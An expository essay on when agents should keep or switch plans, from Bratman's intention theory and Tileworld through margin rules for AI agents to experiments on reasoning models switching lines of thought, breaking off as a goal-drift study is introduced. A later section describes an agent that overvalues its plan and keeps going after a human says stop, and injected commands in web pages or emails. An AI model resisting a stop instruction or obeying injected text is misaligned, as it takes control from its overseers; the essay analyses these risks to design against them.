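People also persist with goals that aren't bodily needs, such as attending a meeting or repairing a machine. Philosophers call such a commitment an intention. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, used intentions to design an artificial agent with limited time to think. The world may change while the agent deliberates, so it cannot keep reconsidering every option. Its plans limit what it has to consider. Once it has decided to attend a meeting, it thinks about how to get there and ignores options that would make it miss the meeting.

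New options pass through two checks that run in parallel:

1. A compatibility filter compares the option with existing plans. If they fit together, the agent deliberates about the option in the ordinary way.
2. An override looks for signs that the option is important. If an incompatible option shows one, the agent suspends the conflicting part of its plan and weighs the two against each other.

An incompatible option that doesn't trigger the override gets no further attention. Both checks have to take much less computation than deliberation, or they would save none.

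Bratman and colleagues illustrate the possible mistakes with Rosie, a robot that brings a new picture tube to repair a computer display.

| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Reconsiders and turns it up | Saves an expensive tube |
| The old tube is repairable | Reconsiders and repairs it | Gains less than the thinking cost |
| The old tube is repairable but worn | Reconsiders, then replaces it as planned | Wastes the thinking |
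| A spare tube, worse than the one it brought | Carries on | Saves the thinking |
| A slightly better spare, easy to compare | Carries on | Misses a cheap gain |
| A slightly better spare, slow to compare | Carries on | Saves more than it loses |

"Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning" calls an agent cautious when it reconsiders its plan and bold when it doesn't. Making the override that triggers reconsideration more sensitive causes more wasted deliberation, and making it less sensitive causes more missed opportunities. No setting removes both problems, because an override that fired exactly when a change was worthwhile would make deliberation redundant. A footnote suggests that an agent could tune itself, raising its thresholds after too much fruitless deliberation and lowering them after too many missed opportunities.

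Like a margin, the override requires a rival to be better by some amount before anything happens. But passing the override only leads the agent to compare the rival with its existing plan, which it may keep, whereas passing a margin causes a switch. A margin also needs an up-to-date score for every candidate, which the filter exists to avoid calculating.

An early implementation did use a literal margin. Pollack and Ringuette tested the design in 1990 in Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent earns points by pushing tiles into holes that appear and disappear. As Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, explains, their override fired when

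points for the new hole − points for the intended hole > v.

With v set to minus infinity, the agent reconsiders for every new hole. The agent can see a hole's points without deliberating, but the points leave out distance, which deliberation takes into account. An agent with v = 3 and a 4-point hole one step away will stop to consider a 9-point hole on the other side of the grid, and may then decide to carry on with the nearer one.

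Cariani objects that points are specific to this game. Replacing them with the overall desirability of each option would make the rule general, but calculating overall desirability is most of what deliberation does, so the check would no longer be easy. Cariani therefore proposes a separate margin for each feature that the agent can assess with almost no effort. A new hole would trigger the override if it were worth many more points or were much closer. The proposal hasn't been tested in simulations, and it has a weakness like that of the boiler with ten settings, because an option that is slightly better on every feature can be much better overall without passing any one margin.

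### Bold and cautious agents

Kinny and Georgeff used a simplified Tileworld in 1991 to find out how often an agent should reconsider. According to Cariani, they compared cautious agents, which deliberated at every clock tick, agents that deliberated after a fixed number of ticks, and bold agents, which finished each plan before deliberating again. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time reconsidering decisions they had already made, while cautious agents did better when it changed very fast. The fixed number of ticks is a dwell time. Cariani criticises all three policies for depending on the clock rather than on what has changed.

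Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld, with fuel to maintain and several kinds of goal, and used the filter instead of a clock. The experiment combined 14 degrees of commitment with 11 speeds of change and ran each combination 51 times for 80,000 ticks. The most committed agent scored higher than the least committed one at every speed, though at the slowest and fastest speeds the difference could have been due to chance. Its advantage first grew with the speed of change and then shrank. In a slow world there are few new options to ignore and plenty of time to consider them. As the world speeds up, time spent thinking lowers the score more, but so does missing an opportunity, since the agent completes a smaller share of its tasks and each one counts for more.

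In one experiment, then, caution works better than boldness in fast-changing worlds, and in the other it never does. The time planning takes probably explains part of the difference. Schut and Wooldridge varied that time in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), using a 20-by-20 grid where an agent only has to reach holes before they vanish. When planning took no time, the bold agent did better until the world's speed reached about 28 on a scale that ran to 80, and the cautious agent did better above that. When planning took four time steps, the cautious agent's performance fell the most. It planned before every move, so it needed 50 steps to cross ten squares, while the bold agent needed 14.

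The cautious agent in this world loses time to planning but has less reason to dither than the hungry animal. Each step towards a hole gives the agent more reason to continue because the hole is now closer, whereas each mouthful gives the animal less reason to keep eating. If no new holes appeared, comparing the holes again would usually lead the agent to the same choice.

Schut and Wooldridge also built an agent that decides for itself when to reconsider. It treats deliberation as one more action and compares its estimated value with that of the next move. In the grid world this becomes a simple test. The agent deliberates if

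distance to the intended hole > average distance to a square / estimated number of new holes.

If the average distance is 10 and about two holes have appeared since the last deliberation, the right-hand side is 5. The agent reconsiders if its hole is eight steps away and carries on if it is three steps away. It therefore becomes more persistent as it approaches the goal and less so as the world changes.

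When planning took no time, this agent beat both fixed policies at every speed. When planning was slow, it scored about the same as the bold agent but made far fewer moves. Surprisingly, it reconsidered earlier when planning took longer. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change during a long planning period, which makes early replanning attractive. Their general theory subtracts a penalty for planning, but the test omits it, so nothing in the test directly discourages the agent from planning when planning is slow. The agent is also given the rate at which holes appear, which few agents outside a simulation would know. Cariani adds that the test leaves out how many points the holes are worth, and doubts that using two such rough quantities amounts to reasoning about reasoning. They may just be another override that needs little computation.

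### Is it rational to keep a plan that looks worse?

Tileworld can show which policy scores more points, but not whether it is rational for an agent to follow that policy when it gives the wrong answer. Bratman holds that it can be. A review of his later essays, *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the view that rationality requires somebody who has adopted a plan to have a special reason for giving it up. Part of the case is that plans save thinking and make people predictable, to others and to themselves. *Rational Planning Agency*, by Bratman, argues that settling questions in advance helps to organise our lives "both over time and socially". If somebody may change their mind about a meeting at any moment, neither they nor the others who are coming can safely arrange a lunch after it.

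A critic can accept all this and still object that the comparison between a plan and its rival should already include any effort wasted or people let down by dropping the plan. If the rival still comes out ahead, the earlier decision is no further reason to keep the plan. Continuing because persistence usually helps, when it clearly doesn't help now, is rule worship. This reasoning also excuses real failures, such as a language-model agent that keeps pursuing a goal its user has replaced.

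The best answer to this is that the agent seldom has the complete comparison, because producing it takes deliberation that the agent doesn't have time for at every turn. Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), which Cariani quotes, therefore judges habits of reconsidering by their consequences, and counts a particular failure to reconsider as rational if it comes from a habit that is reasonable to have. In one of the six cases, Rosie ignores a slightly better tube because comparing the tubes would take too long. Carrying on is better than deliberating and then changing, so it isn't a mistake.

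A quick look can also be poorer evidence than the original decision. Suppose an agent deliberated carefully and judged its plan better than a rival by 2 points, with a typical error of 1, and a quick look now makes the rival seem better by 5, with a typical error of 3. If nothing has changed and the errors are independent, the careful estimate should get nine times the weight of the quick one. The combined estimate is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 5, so the plan is still ahead by 1.3 points. If the quick look reveals a change in the situation, the old estimate should no longer get that much weight.

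These arguments defend an agent that keeps its plan without reopening the question, but not one that keeps its plan after deliberating, counting every cost and finding the plan worse. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman accepts this limit for people and defends a restricted two-tier view, in which the value of a habit can justify not reconsidering but can't justify overruling the result of reconsidering. On this view, an agent should use a margin to decide whether to deliberate again. If it does deliberate, it should choose the better option, with the costs of switching included.

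An unrestricted view would let the value of the habit justify keeping the plan even then. The strongest case for this view is one in which others can predict what the agent will do. Suppose you will help me today only if you expect me to help you tomorrow, and that I gain 10 from your help and lose 3 by helping you. Tomorrow I will already have your help, so if I reconsider, I will stay at home. If you can tell that I would reconsider, you won't help me today. I therefore end up with 7 if I am an agent that keeps its plan and nothing if I am one that reconsiders. The critic replies that this shows it is useful to be an agent that keeps its plan, not that helping is rational when tomorrow comes.

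Bratman agrees with the critic about reflective people, but conjectures that the unrestricted view may be better for designing artificial planners. A designer chooses the whole policy before any particular case arises, so can reasonably choose the one with the best results overall, even if it sometimes requires the agent to carry on after seeing that doing so is worse.

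## Margin rules for the plans of AI agents

Designers of AI agents have to choose a policy for switching plans, because an agent can usually make a new plan at any time. For example, an agent that books a trip or repairs a program makes a plan, takes a step, checks the result and may then replan. The simplest design replans after every step and follows whichever plan now has the lowest estimated cost. This rule is memoryless and fails when two plans are nearly tied.

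Howard (2025), in *The Irrational Machine*, calls the result plan churn and illustrates it with a robot on a grid. The costs of three squares near the start vary by about 1 per cent at each planning cycle, and three routes to the goal have almost the same total cost. Nothing important changes on the map, but the robot keeps rewriting its first three steps. Rounding errors, or the order in which the planner stores equally good routes, can have the same effect. If the routes start in opposite directions, the robot may step back and forth without getting far along any of them.

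Howard's test for churn combines a high rate of replanning, large changes to the first few steps, and almost no improvement in cost. In agents built on language models, plans also vary because the model can write different plans and score them differently each time, even from the same facts. Models can also switch too often within a single chain of thought.

### Commit with margin

Howard's remedy, "commit-with-margin", has three parts:

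1. A new plan replaces the incumbent only if its estimated cost is lower by at least a margin Δ.
2. Once the agent adopts a plan, it carries out the first few steps without reconsidering.
3. The agent averages fluctuating costs over recent planning cycles, so that a brief wobble has little effect.

Overrides end the commitment early if the predicted risk passes a limit, if a new plan is better by several times the margin, or if a new observation undermines the plan. Suppose a delivery robot's current plan has 100 seconds left, the margin is 5 seconds, the robot commits for 10 seconds at a time, and a gain of 15 seconds triggers an override. A new plan that takes 97 seconds doesn't replace the current one. One that takes 92 seconds can replace it only when the commitment ends, and one that takes 80 seconds replaces it at once. If the robot learns that a door on its route has been locked, it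 replans immediately.

For agents that keep refining a good plan, Howard adds the switching cost to the new plan's cost and suggests a margin of 1 to 2 per cent of the cost of the whole task. Howard also suggests a larger margin for older plans, but this is doubtful because comparing remaining costs already accounts for the work done under an old plan, and the old plan's assumptions are more likely to be out of date.

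Howard proposes these rules but reports no test of them. The paper's only simulation is of an agent that remembers eating poisoned food and avoids the squares where it had bad experiences. In one case the agent took 12 moves to reach food that was 10 moves away. This agent doesn't dither, and a margin wouldn't help it, because its scores are consistently wrong in the same direction.

### Noise in the scores

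Suppose an agent generates eight new plans at every step and compares them with its current plan. All nine are equally good, but at each step the agent scores them anew, each with an independent Gaussian error of standard deviation 1. Each plan is equally likely to get the best score, so a memoryless rule, which always picks the plan with the best score, drops the current plan 8 times in 9.

With a margin of 3, a fresh plan has to beat the incumbent by 3 points. The difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √2, so each fresh plan has a 1.7 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that at least one of the eight does is therefore at most 8 × 1.7, or about 14 per cent. The exact figure is about 9 per cent, because several plans often clear the margin together when the incumbent's score is low by chance.

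| Margin | Chance of a switch at each step | Average switches in 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 17.8 |
| 1 | 64% | 12.8 |
| 2 | 31% | 6.2 |
| 3 | 9% | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1.5% | 0.3 |

All these switches are useless, since the plans are equally good. With 80 fresh plans instead of eight, an agent with a margin of 3 would switch in 30 per cent of steps. An agent that generates many plans therefore needs a wider margin, unless it also scores them more accurately.

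The margin also blocks real improvements. A plan that is truly better than the incumbent by 2 points passes a margin of 3 in only 24 per cent of comparisons. If the agent scores every plan four times and averages the results, the standard deviation halves, and a margin of 1.5 limits useless switches to the same 9 per cent. The better plan then passes in 76 per cent of comparisons.

The agent also has to rescore the incumbent plan. When it picks the highest-scoring of nine equally good plans, random error inflates the winner's score by about 1.5 points on average. If the agent keeps that old score, the error adds a hidden margin that every later plan must overcome.

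A route planner with a good map may make very small errors, but research plans are much harder to rank. Suppose a model picks the better of two research proposals only 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

If the errors were Gaussian and every pair had the same true gap, that success rate would mean a gap of about 0.36 standard deviations of the scoring error. With a margin of 3 standard deviations, the better proposal would replace the worse one in 3.1 per cent of comparisons, and the worse would replace the better in 0.9 per cent. Switches would be rare, and about 78 per cent of them would be improvements.

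But this holds only if large errors are rarer than small ones and don't repeat. If a model consistently overrates a certain kind of proposal, a wide lead may reflect only that bias, and averaging many scores won't remove it. For a research agent with this bias, a failed experiment is a better reason to change plans than a new ranking of the same proposals.

### How often a plan can change

In adaptive control, switching ends because the scores never fall, one of them stays bounded and the set of candidates is finite. Plans don't meet these conditions. The estimated work remaining in a plan falls as the agent completes steps and rises when something goes wrong. New plans also keep arriving, so limiting how often the agent can return to an old plan doesn't limit how many new ones it can try.

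An agent can keep switching plans forever even if every switch passes a margin of 5 minutes. Suppose its current plan has 30 minutes left, and it switches to a new plan that seems to need 24. After a few steps it finds that the new plan really needs 30, and by then another plan seems to need 24, so it switches again. New plans often seem shorter than they are because the agent hasn't yet run into their problems.

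A weaker guarantee still holds. Let C₀ be the first plan's estimated remaining cost, and let U be the sum of all later increases in the estimate for whichever plan is in use. If each switch must cut the estimate by at least Δ, then N switches cut it by at least NΔ. The estimate can't fall below zero, so NΔ can't exceed C₀ + U, and therefore

N ≤ (C₀ + U)/Δ.

If the first estimate is 60 minutes, later increases total 15 minutes and the margin is 5 minutes, the agent can switch at most 15 times, however many plans it considers. Completed work reduces this limit because it also lowers the estimate. If completed work lowers the estimate by 50 minutes, 25 minutes are left for switches, and the agent can switch at most five times.

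In the endless-switching example, U grows by 6 minutes after every switch, so the limit keeps rising. Noise also raises U. If an agent keeps re-scoring an unchanged plan with an error of standard deviation 1, U grows by an average of 0.56 points each time. After 100 re-scorings, U is about 56, which allows up to about 19 needless switches at a margin of 3. A designer can log U during a task. A large value means that the estimates are either noisy or too optimistic.

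*Eureka's* two-threshold law, used earlier for the thermostat, sets a limit on switches that counts only movement of the true value. For two fixed plans and a margin of 3 minutes each way, the thresholds for the difference in time are 6 minutes apart. If each plan's estimate can be wrong by up to 1 minute, the difference can be wrong by up to 2, and subtracting twice that error from 6 leaves an effective distance of 2 minutes. If the true difference moves by 20 minutes in total, there can then be at most 11 switches, compared with 4 if the estimates were exact. If the true difference doesn't change, noise can cause at most one switch. The law requires a known maximum error, so it doesn't apply to Gaussian noise, which has no maximum. It also doesn't cover a stream of new plans.

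*Eureka* also applies a cost-benefit test before the system changes its own structure, such as its division into specialised agents. Among four policies for such changes, this one had the lowest median cost and the highest success rate, 60.55 per cent.

If an agent controls a physical machine, a limit on switches doesn't guarantee stability, just as in supervisory control. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, consider an agent that switches between control strategies and also adjusts them. Each strategy has an energy-like function that falls while the strategy runs, but adjusting the strategy can raise it. To guarantee stability, the function has to fall faster than the adjustments raise it, and the switches have to be far enough apart on average. For the earlier systems A and B, whose functions fall at a rate of 2 per second, the average dwell time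 had to exceed 1.15 seconds. If adjustments raised the functions at a rate of 1 per second, the net rate of fall would halve and the required dwell time would double to 2.3 seconds.

### Repair, replan or abandon

Agents can also change part of a plan and keep the rest. In *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, Tewari (2026) works out when each of these three responses is best after a failure, such as a cancelled flight or a tool that stops responding. The choice depends on how much of the plan the failure affects, since later actions may rely on the failed action's result. In a chain of 30 actions, each dependent on the one before, a single random failure forces the agent to recheck 15.5 actions on average, compared with 5.5 if the actions form three separate chains of ten.

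Replanning gives the best plan available from the current situation, while repair usually gives a somewhat worse one. But repair changes fewer actions, and changes are costly when other people or agents rely on the plan. Tewari calls the cost per changed action the stability price. The values of the two responses are:

- repair: value of the best plan − loss of quality − cost of repair − stability price × actions changed;
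- replan: value of the best plan − cost of planning − stability price × actions changed.

The agent gives up if neither is worth more than its alternative, such as handing the task to a human. Otherwise it repairs shallow damage and replans after deep damage. With the illustrative numbers that Tewari uses for a plan of 30 actions, replanning becomes better than repair when the damage reaches these shares of the plan:

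| Stability price | Planning costs 3 | Planning is free |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 65% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 74% |
| 0.85 | Never | Never |

If planning uses no resources and nobody else relies on the plan, the agent should replan after any damage to it. Tewari concludes that as planning uses fewer resources, coordination becomes the only reason to keep a damaged plan, and that designers should penalize agents for the changes they make.

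This conclusion assumes that the agent knows what each plan is worth. If its scores are noisy, a new plan may look better without being better, and an agent that keeps reversing its route wastes the steps it has already taken. Noise is therefore another reason to keep a plan, even when the agent works alone and planning takes no time or compute.

Tewari's model of repeated disruptions adds a fixed penalty for every revision. The plan gradually stops fitting the situation, and the best policy is to revise it only when the mismatch passes a threshold. Mismatches below the threshold form an inaction band, like the one Dixit found for firms with sunk costs, in which the agent keeps a plan it would not choose if it were starting over. More frequent disruptions widened the band in 22 of 25 randomly chosen versions of the model, probably because a repaired plan soon breaks again.

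Each repair also adds "patch debt", the ongoing cost of working with a patched plan. In one of Tewari's examples, a fresh plan costs 3.8, repairing moderate damage costs about 0.7, and every repair adds 0.09 to the cost of each later period. After a fifth repair, the debt would cost 0.45 per period. Replanning instead of making that repair would cost 3.1 more but clear the debt, so the savings would cover the extra cost in about seven periods. If the debt can't grow large enough to outweigh the extra cost of replanning, the best policy may be to keep patching forever. The model assumes that every repair adds debt, but a repair that tidies up the plan could reduce it.

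Measuring the damage is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision. If the damage is almost always deep and replanning is better than giving up, the agent can replan without measuring it.

Tewari proved these results and checked them with a separate program, which evaluated the one-disruption model 1.6 million times and found no violations. These checks support the mathematics, but they involved no agent, so they don't show that real repair costs or patch debts behave as the model assumes.

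Tewari's evidence about agents comes from a benchmark by Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, in which AI agents revise a travel itinerary after bookings fall through. The agents either planned the whole trip again, repaired the plan level by level, or edited it locally. Tewari reports that repair methods kept 86 to 92 per cent of the itinerary, while full replanning kept 57 to 65 per cent. Level-by-level repair succeeded at least as often as replanning, except when the strongest model replanned after several simultaneous disruptions.

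With that same model and a single disruption, the two methods tied on success, but repair was six times as stable. A traveller who has already told friends when to meet should therefore prefer repair, while one with no commitments has little reason to prefer either. The pattern fits Tewari's threshold, since replanning did better only when the damage was severe and the planner was good. But Tewari didn't fit the model to the data, and the benchmark compares ways of revising a plan, not margin widths.

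### Timers instead of margins

Some agents limit replanning with timers instead of comparing the new plan's score with the old one's. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) describes BRACE, a controller for robots that use a language model as planner. BRACE allows replanning only after a trigger, such as a failed action, and only if enough steps have passed since the last call to the planner and since the last change of plan. Repeated failures can override these two dwell times. BRACE also limits the length of the planner's input text, and a separate module can prune that text to make the planner answer faster.

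In a hard version of a task in which robots hand over a shoe, BRACE with pruning succeeded in 80 per cent of runs, while the same system without either never succeeded. The gain didn't come from replanning less, because the successful system called the planner 36.8 times per run and the failing one 30.4 times. The comparison also doesn't separate the controller from the pruning. On two easier tasks, where every version succeeded, Liu and colleagues tested the parts separately and measured how often the planner missed its deadline:

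| Task | Neither | Pruning alone | Controller alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 85.5% | 3.6% | 85.3% | 4.7% |
| Shoe handover | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

In navigation, all of the improvement came from pruning. In the handover, the controller halved the missed deadlines and cut the average wait from 9.1 to 4.2 seconds, and adding pruning cut it to 3.5 seconds.

Liu and colleagues also varied the timers in a simplified simulation where too much replanning causes deadlocks. These are the results with the fastest detection of deadlocks:

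| Steps between planner calls | Steps before a plan can change | Success | Planner calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 98.3% | 14.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 81.7% | 22.9 |
| 0 | 2 | 75.0% | 24.4 |
| 3 | 2 | 78.3% | 21.8 |

The best run had both timers at zero. Runs with timers even made more calls to the planner, perhaps because agents that had to wait stayed stuck for longer. Slower detection of deadlocks did much more harm, cutting success from 98.3 to 25 per cent even without timers. Without BRACE, the agents succeeded in 5 per cent of runs and made 167 calls. These results don't support the timers themselves, and they don't test a margin, because BRACE accepts any plan the planner returns.

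*AgentCollab* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies switching between models instead of plans. A small, fast model handles most steps and checks after each one whether it is making progress. If it isn't, a large model takes over until progress resumes or it reaches a step limit. The limit is fixed in one version and grows with each consecutive failure in the other.

On 289 web research questions, the growing limit reduced the switching ratio, which measures how often the two models alternate, from 49.64 to 45.07. Accuracy rose from 32.5 to 33.9 per cent, or about four more correct answers, and speed rose from 1.32 to 1.36 times that of the large model alone. Fewer switches save time partly because a model that keeps control can reuse its stored processing of earlier text.

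By contrast, accuracy fell from 33.9 to 31.8 per cent when the small model checked its progress only every five steps, while the speedup rose to 1.43 times. An agent can therefore check its progress often and still switch rarely, which isn't possible with a timer that blocks the checks.

### Instructions that should bypass the margin

Howard's overrides cover danger, large gains and new facts, but not a human's instruction to stop. A margin exists because scores are noisy and changing plans is disruptive. An instruction to stop withdraws the agent's permission to continue and is not a noisy estimate of which plan is best, so the agent shouldn't weigh it against the value of its plan.

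If a designer instead treats the instruction to stop as a 100-point penalty on continuing, an agent that values its plan at 120 points more than stopping will carry on. This is most likely when the agent has overestimated its plan, which is when a human most needs to be able to stop it. Even with a larger penalty, the agent will carry on if it overestimates the plan by enough.

The same reasoning applies to other instructions that change what the agent may do, such as cancelling the goal, forbidding an action or lowering a spending limit. If a user says "don't email the client", the agent should drop every plan that includes the email, however good its score. It can then choose among the remaining plans with the usual margin.

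Messages that aren't instructions should only change the plans' scores. If a user mentions that the train might be quicker, the agent can re-estimate both journeys and keep its present plan if the gain is small. If the user says to take the train, that is an instruction. When the agent can't tell whether the user meant a message as an instruction, it should ask, and pause first if the next step would be hard to undo.

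A stop command also has to bypass timers and the planner, so it should go directly to the part of the system that carries out actions. In one simulation by Liu and colleagues, with eight agents and no BRACE, the slowest 5 per cent of planner calls took more than 8.5 seconds. An agent that had to call its planner before stopping might keep acting for all that time.

An agent that has to stop at once may first need to bring its current action to a safe state. A robot arm holding a heavy object should lower it, and a program halfway through changing a database should undo or finish the change, whichever is safe. Designers should set these procedures in advance and keep them short, because otherwise an agent could count the rest of its task as part of stopping safely.

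One objection to an agent that always obeys at once is that people change their minds, so it may switch plans as often as an agent with no margin. It could also disrupt others who rely on its plan, which is the harm the stability price represents. The agent can reduce both problems by stopping and then explaining what the change would involve, such as losing a non-refundable booking if the destination changes. If the agent was keeping the plan for the sake of the person who now wants to change it, that part of the stability price no longer applies.

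Another objection is that an attacker could abuse the override. A web page or an email that the agent reads may contain text that looks like a command, so the agent has to check that an instruction comes from someone authorized to give it. The check can be looser for instructions to stop than for instructions to start, because a false stop usually only causes a delay. Many factories let anyone press the emergency stop but restrict who may restart the machine.

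Restarting should also require a clear instruction. If the agent could resume whenever its plan's score was high enough, it might start again within seconds, since the score may never have fallen.

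## Experiments on language models that switch too often or too seldom

Language models can switch among candidates even while answering a single question. A reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers, may start with algebra, switch to geometry and later return to algebra. Each line of reasoning is a candidate, and the one the model is following is the incumbent. Nobody sets a margin for these switches, so how easily they happen depends on the model's training and the text in its context. Experiments have found that some models drop good ideas too soon and others stick to outdated ones.

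### Dropping a good idea too soon

In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) use "underthinking" to mean leaving a promising line of reasoning before it reaches an answer. They mainly studied two early open reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, on hard mathematics and science questions. To count switches, they collected phrases that signal a new approach, such as "alternatively", from QwQ's answers. Another language model then searched every answer for such phrases and judged whether each one marked a real change or was only a habit of style. The text between two real changes counted as one thought.

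On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school mathematics contest, wrong answers had about five times as many switches between thoughts as right ones (418 per cent more). One wrong answer had 25 thoughts. In the first, which took 411 tokens (words or parts of words), the model correctly identified two equations as ellipses. It then dropped this idea, wrote about 7,270 more tokens and guessed.

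This correlation does not show that switching causes errors. A hard problem makes a model more likely to fail and also gives it more reason to try another approach. Wang and colleagues found that models switched more on harder problems. Wrong answers were also 225 per cent longer than correct ones, so they had only about 60 per cent more switches per token.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the abandoned thoughts were correct. They gave two other models the problem, the correct answer and one thought at a time, and prompted each model to score its confidence that the thought could lead to the answer. A thought counted as correct if either model gave it the top score. By this measure, over 70 per cent of wrong answers contained at least one correct thought.

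That figure may be too high. When Wang and colleagues checked the method on 55 thoughts that had ended in wrong answers, it passed 18 per cent of them. If such mistakes are independent, an answer made up of six useless thoughts has a 70 per cent chance of containing at least one that passes.

### A penalty on switching words

A better test of cause and effect is to make switching harder and see whether accuracy rises. At each step, a language model scores every possible next token, and a higher score makes a token more likely. Wang and colleagues subtract α from the scores of words that signal a switch during the first β tokens of each thought.

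If the model always wrote the highest-scoring token, α would be an additive margin, because a switching word's score would have to exceed every other token's by α. But models usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the margin only makes a switching word less likely. With α at 3, the odds of a switching word fall by a factor of e³, or about 20. A word with a 50 per cent chance drops to 5 per cent, while one with a 99 per cent chance drops only to 83 per cent. The margin applies only for the first β tokens after the last switch, so β works like a dwell time.

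Wang and colleagues tried different settings with QwQ on 60 problems from the 2022 and 2023 contests. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| α | β = 300 tokens | β = 400 | β = 500 | β = 600 | β = 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35.2 | 39.3 | 38.5 | 39.8 | 37.1 |
| 5 | 37.0 | 37.1 | 38.7 | 39.4 | 39.4 |
| 10 | 39.0 | 37.1 | 39.1 | 38.0 | 39.0 |
| 20 | 39.4 | 38.4 | 39.2 | 38.0 | 38.3 |

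They chose an α of 3 and a β of 600, which had the highest score. But three other settings were only 0.4 points behind, and with 32 answers per problem, chance alone can move a score by about a point. The table also has no result for an α of zero, so it doesn't show whether any penalty was better than none. The main experiment made that comparison:

| Model and test | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Switching words per answer |
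|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, hardest MATH500 problems | 83.1% | 83.7% | 12.6 → 5.7 |
| QwQ, graduate-level science | 57.6% | 59.1% | 21.1 → 7.3 |
| QwQ, AIME 2024 | 38.3% | 44.1% | 16.1 → 13.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 61.4% | 64.1% | 8.2 → 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8% | 74.8% | 13.8 → 5.7 |

Accuracy rose in every row, which is better evidence that some switches do harm than the correlation is. But the largest gain, 5.8 points, came with the smallest reduction in switching words, 14 per cent. On the science questions, the penalty removed 65 per cent of switching words and accuracy rose by only 1.5 points. The number of switches therefore seems to matter less than which ones the penalty prevents. Simply asking DeepSeek-R1 to finish each idea hardly reduced switching, and accuracy fell to 72.4 per cent.

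### Persisting only with promising ideas

The main objection to the penalty is that it treats promising and hopeless thoughts alike. A model that has just found a contradiction needs to change its approach, and the penalty makes this less likely. With α at 3, a strong preference for switching can still outweigh the penalty, but with α at 20 the penalty practically prevents switching until β tokens have passed.

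Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *SmartSwitch*. They propose that each time a model abandons a thought, a second model trained to grade reasoning scores that thought. If the score is above 0.7, the system deletes the switch, returns to the end of the old thought and adds a sentence encouraging the first model to explore it further. It does this at most three times per problem.

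SmartSwitch raised the accuracy of a small model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on AIME 2024 from 28.9 to 40.0 per cent, compared with 31.3 per cent for Wang and colleagues' penalty. On AIME 2025, it raised accuracy from 20.0 to 36.7 per cent with the same grader, but only to between 21.1 and 24.8 per cent with other graders. Intervening at every switch, up to the same limit of three, gave 18.9 per cent, so encouraging persistence everywhere did not help.

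The results depend heavily on the exact threshold. These are the accuracies on AIME 2024:

| Threshold | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 28.9% | 55.5% | 69.7% | 72.6% | 79.5% |
| 0.68 | 30.0% | 53.3% | 66.7% | 63.3% | 73.3% |
| 0.69 | 30.0% | 43.3% | 70.0% | 63.3% | 73.3% |
| 0.70 | 40.0% | 66.7% | 76.7% | 76.7% | 86.7% |
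| 0.71 | 30.0% | 43.3% | 70.0% | 63.3% | 73.3% |

At the three neighbouring thresholds, 10 of the 15 results are worse than no intervention. There is no obvious reason why a threshold of 0.70 on the grader's score should work so much better for five different models. Zhang and colleagues say they averaged accuracy over 32 answers per problem, but every SmartSwitch result in the table matches a whole number of the 30 problems solved, as a single run would give. Accuracy on a single run of 30 problems can easily vary by several points, so the large gains at 0.70 may be partly luck.

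Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SteadyThought*, train the model itself to persist, instead of intervening while it reasons. Their method has four steps:

1. Find the switches in the model's answers to mathematics problems, using switching words and sudden rises in the model's uncertainty about the next token.
2. Take the thought before each switch and make the model continue it to a final answer, with switching words all but banned.
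3. Keep the thought only if this continuation reaches the right answer.
4. Train the model to prefer that continuation to what it originally wrote after the switch.

They compared the trained models with the originals on three mathematics tests and one programming test, and also tried Wang and colleagues' penalty. These are the averages:

| Model | Original accuracy | Change with penalty | Change with SteadyThought | Tokens with SteadyThought |
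|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 55.4% | +0.5 points | +1.9 points | −30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.2% | +1.8 points | +4.0 points | −35% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 79.7% | +1.2 points | +2.3 points | −19% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.9% | +0.1 points | +2.9 points | −20% |

The penalty helped much less here than it had for QwQ on AIME 2024. SteadyThought's 4-point gain for Qwen3-8B came mostly from programming, where accuracy rose from 71.8 to 83.2 per cent. The penalty and two other methods of reducing switching or reflection also raised the programming score by 8 to 12 points, so this gain wasn't specific to SteadyThought.

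The training examples include only cases where persisting was right, so the model could have learned to persist with bad ideas too. Peng and colleagues tested for this by making models continue from a wrong first thought. Accuracy after training rose from 13.2 to 20.3 per cent for the smallest model and from 23.5 to 26.6 per cent for Qwen3-8B, so training hadn't made them worse at recovering.

The preferred continuations were usually much shorter than the originals, so the training may also have taught the models to be brief. The scoring formula corrects for length, but the experiment doesn't fully separate brevity from persistence.

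### Keeping an old goal

A model can also fail to switch when it should. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. The agents' long-term goal was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in, but they first had to maximise profits for between 2 and 64 simulated quarters. Their instructions told them to return to the emissions goal and sell their high-emission shares once the fund reached a target size.

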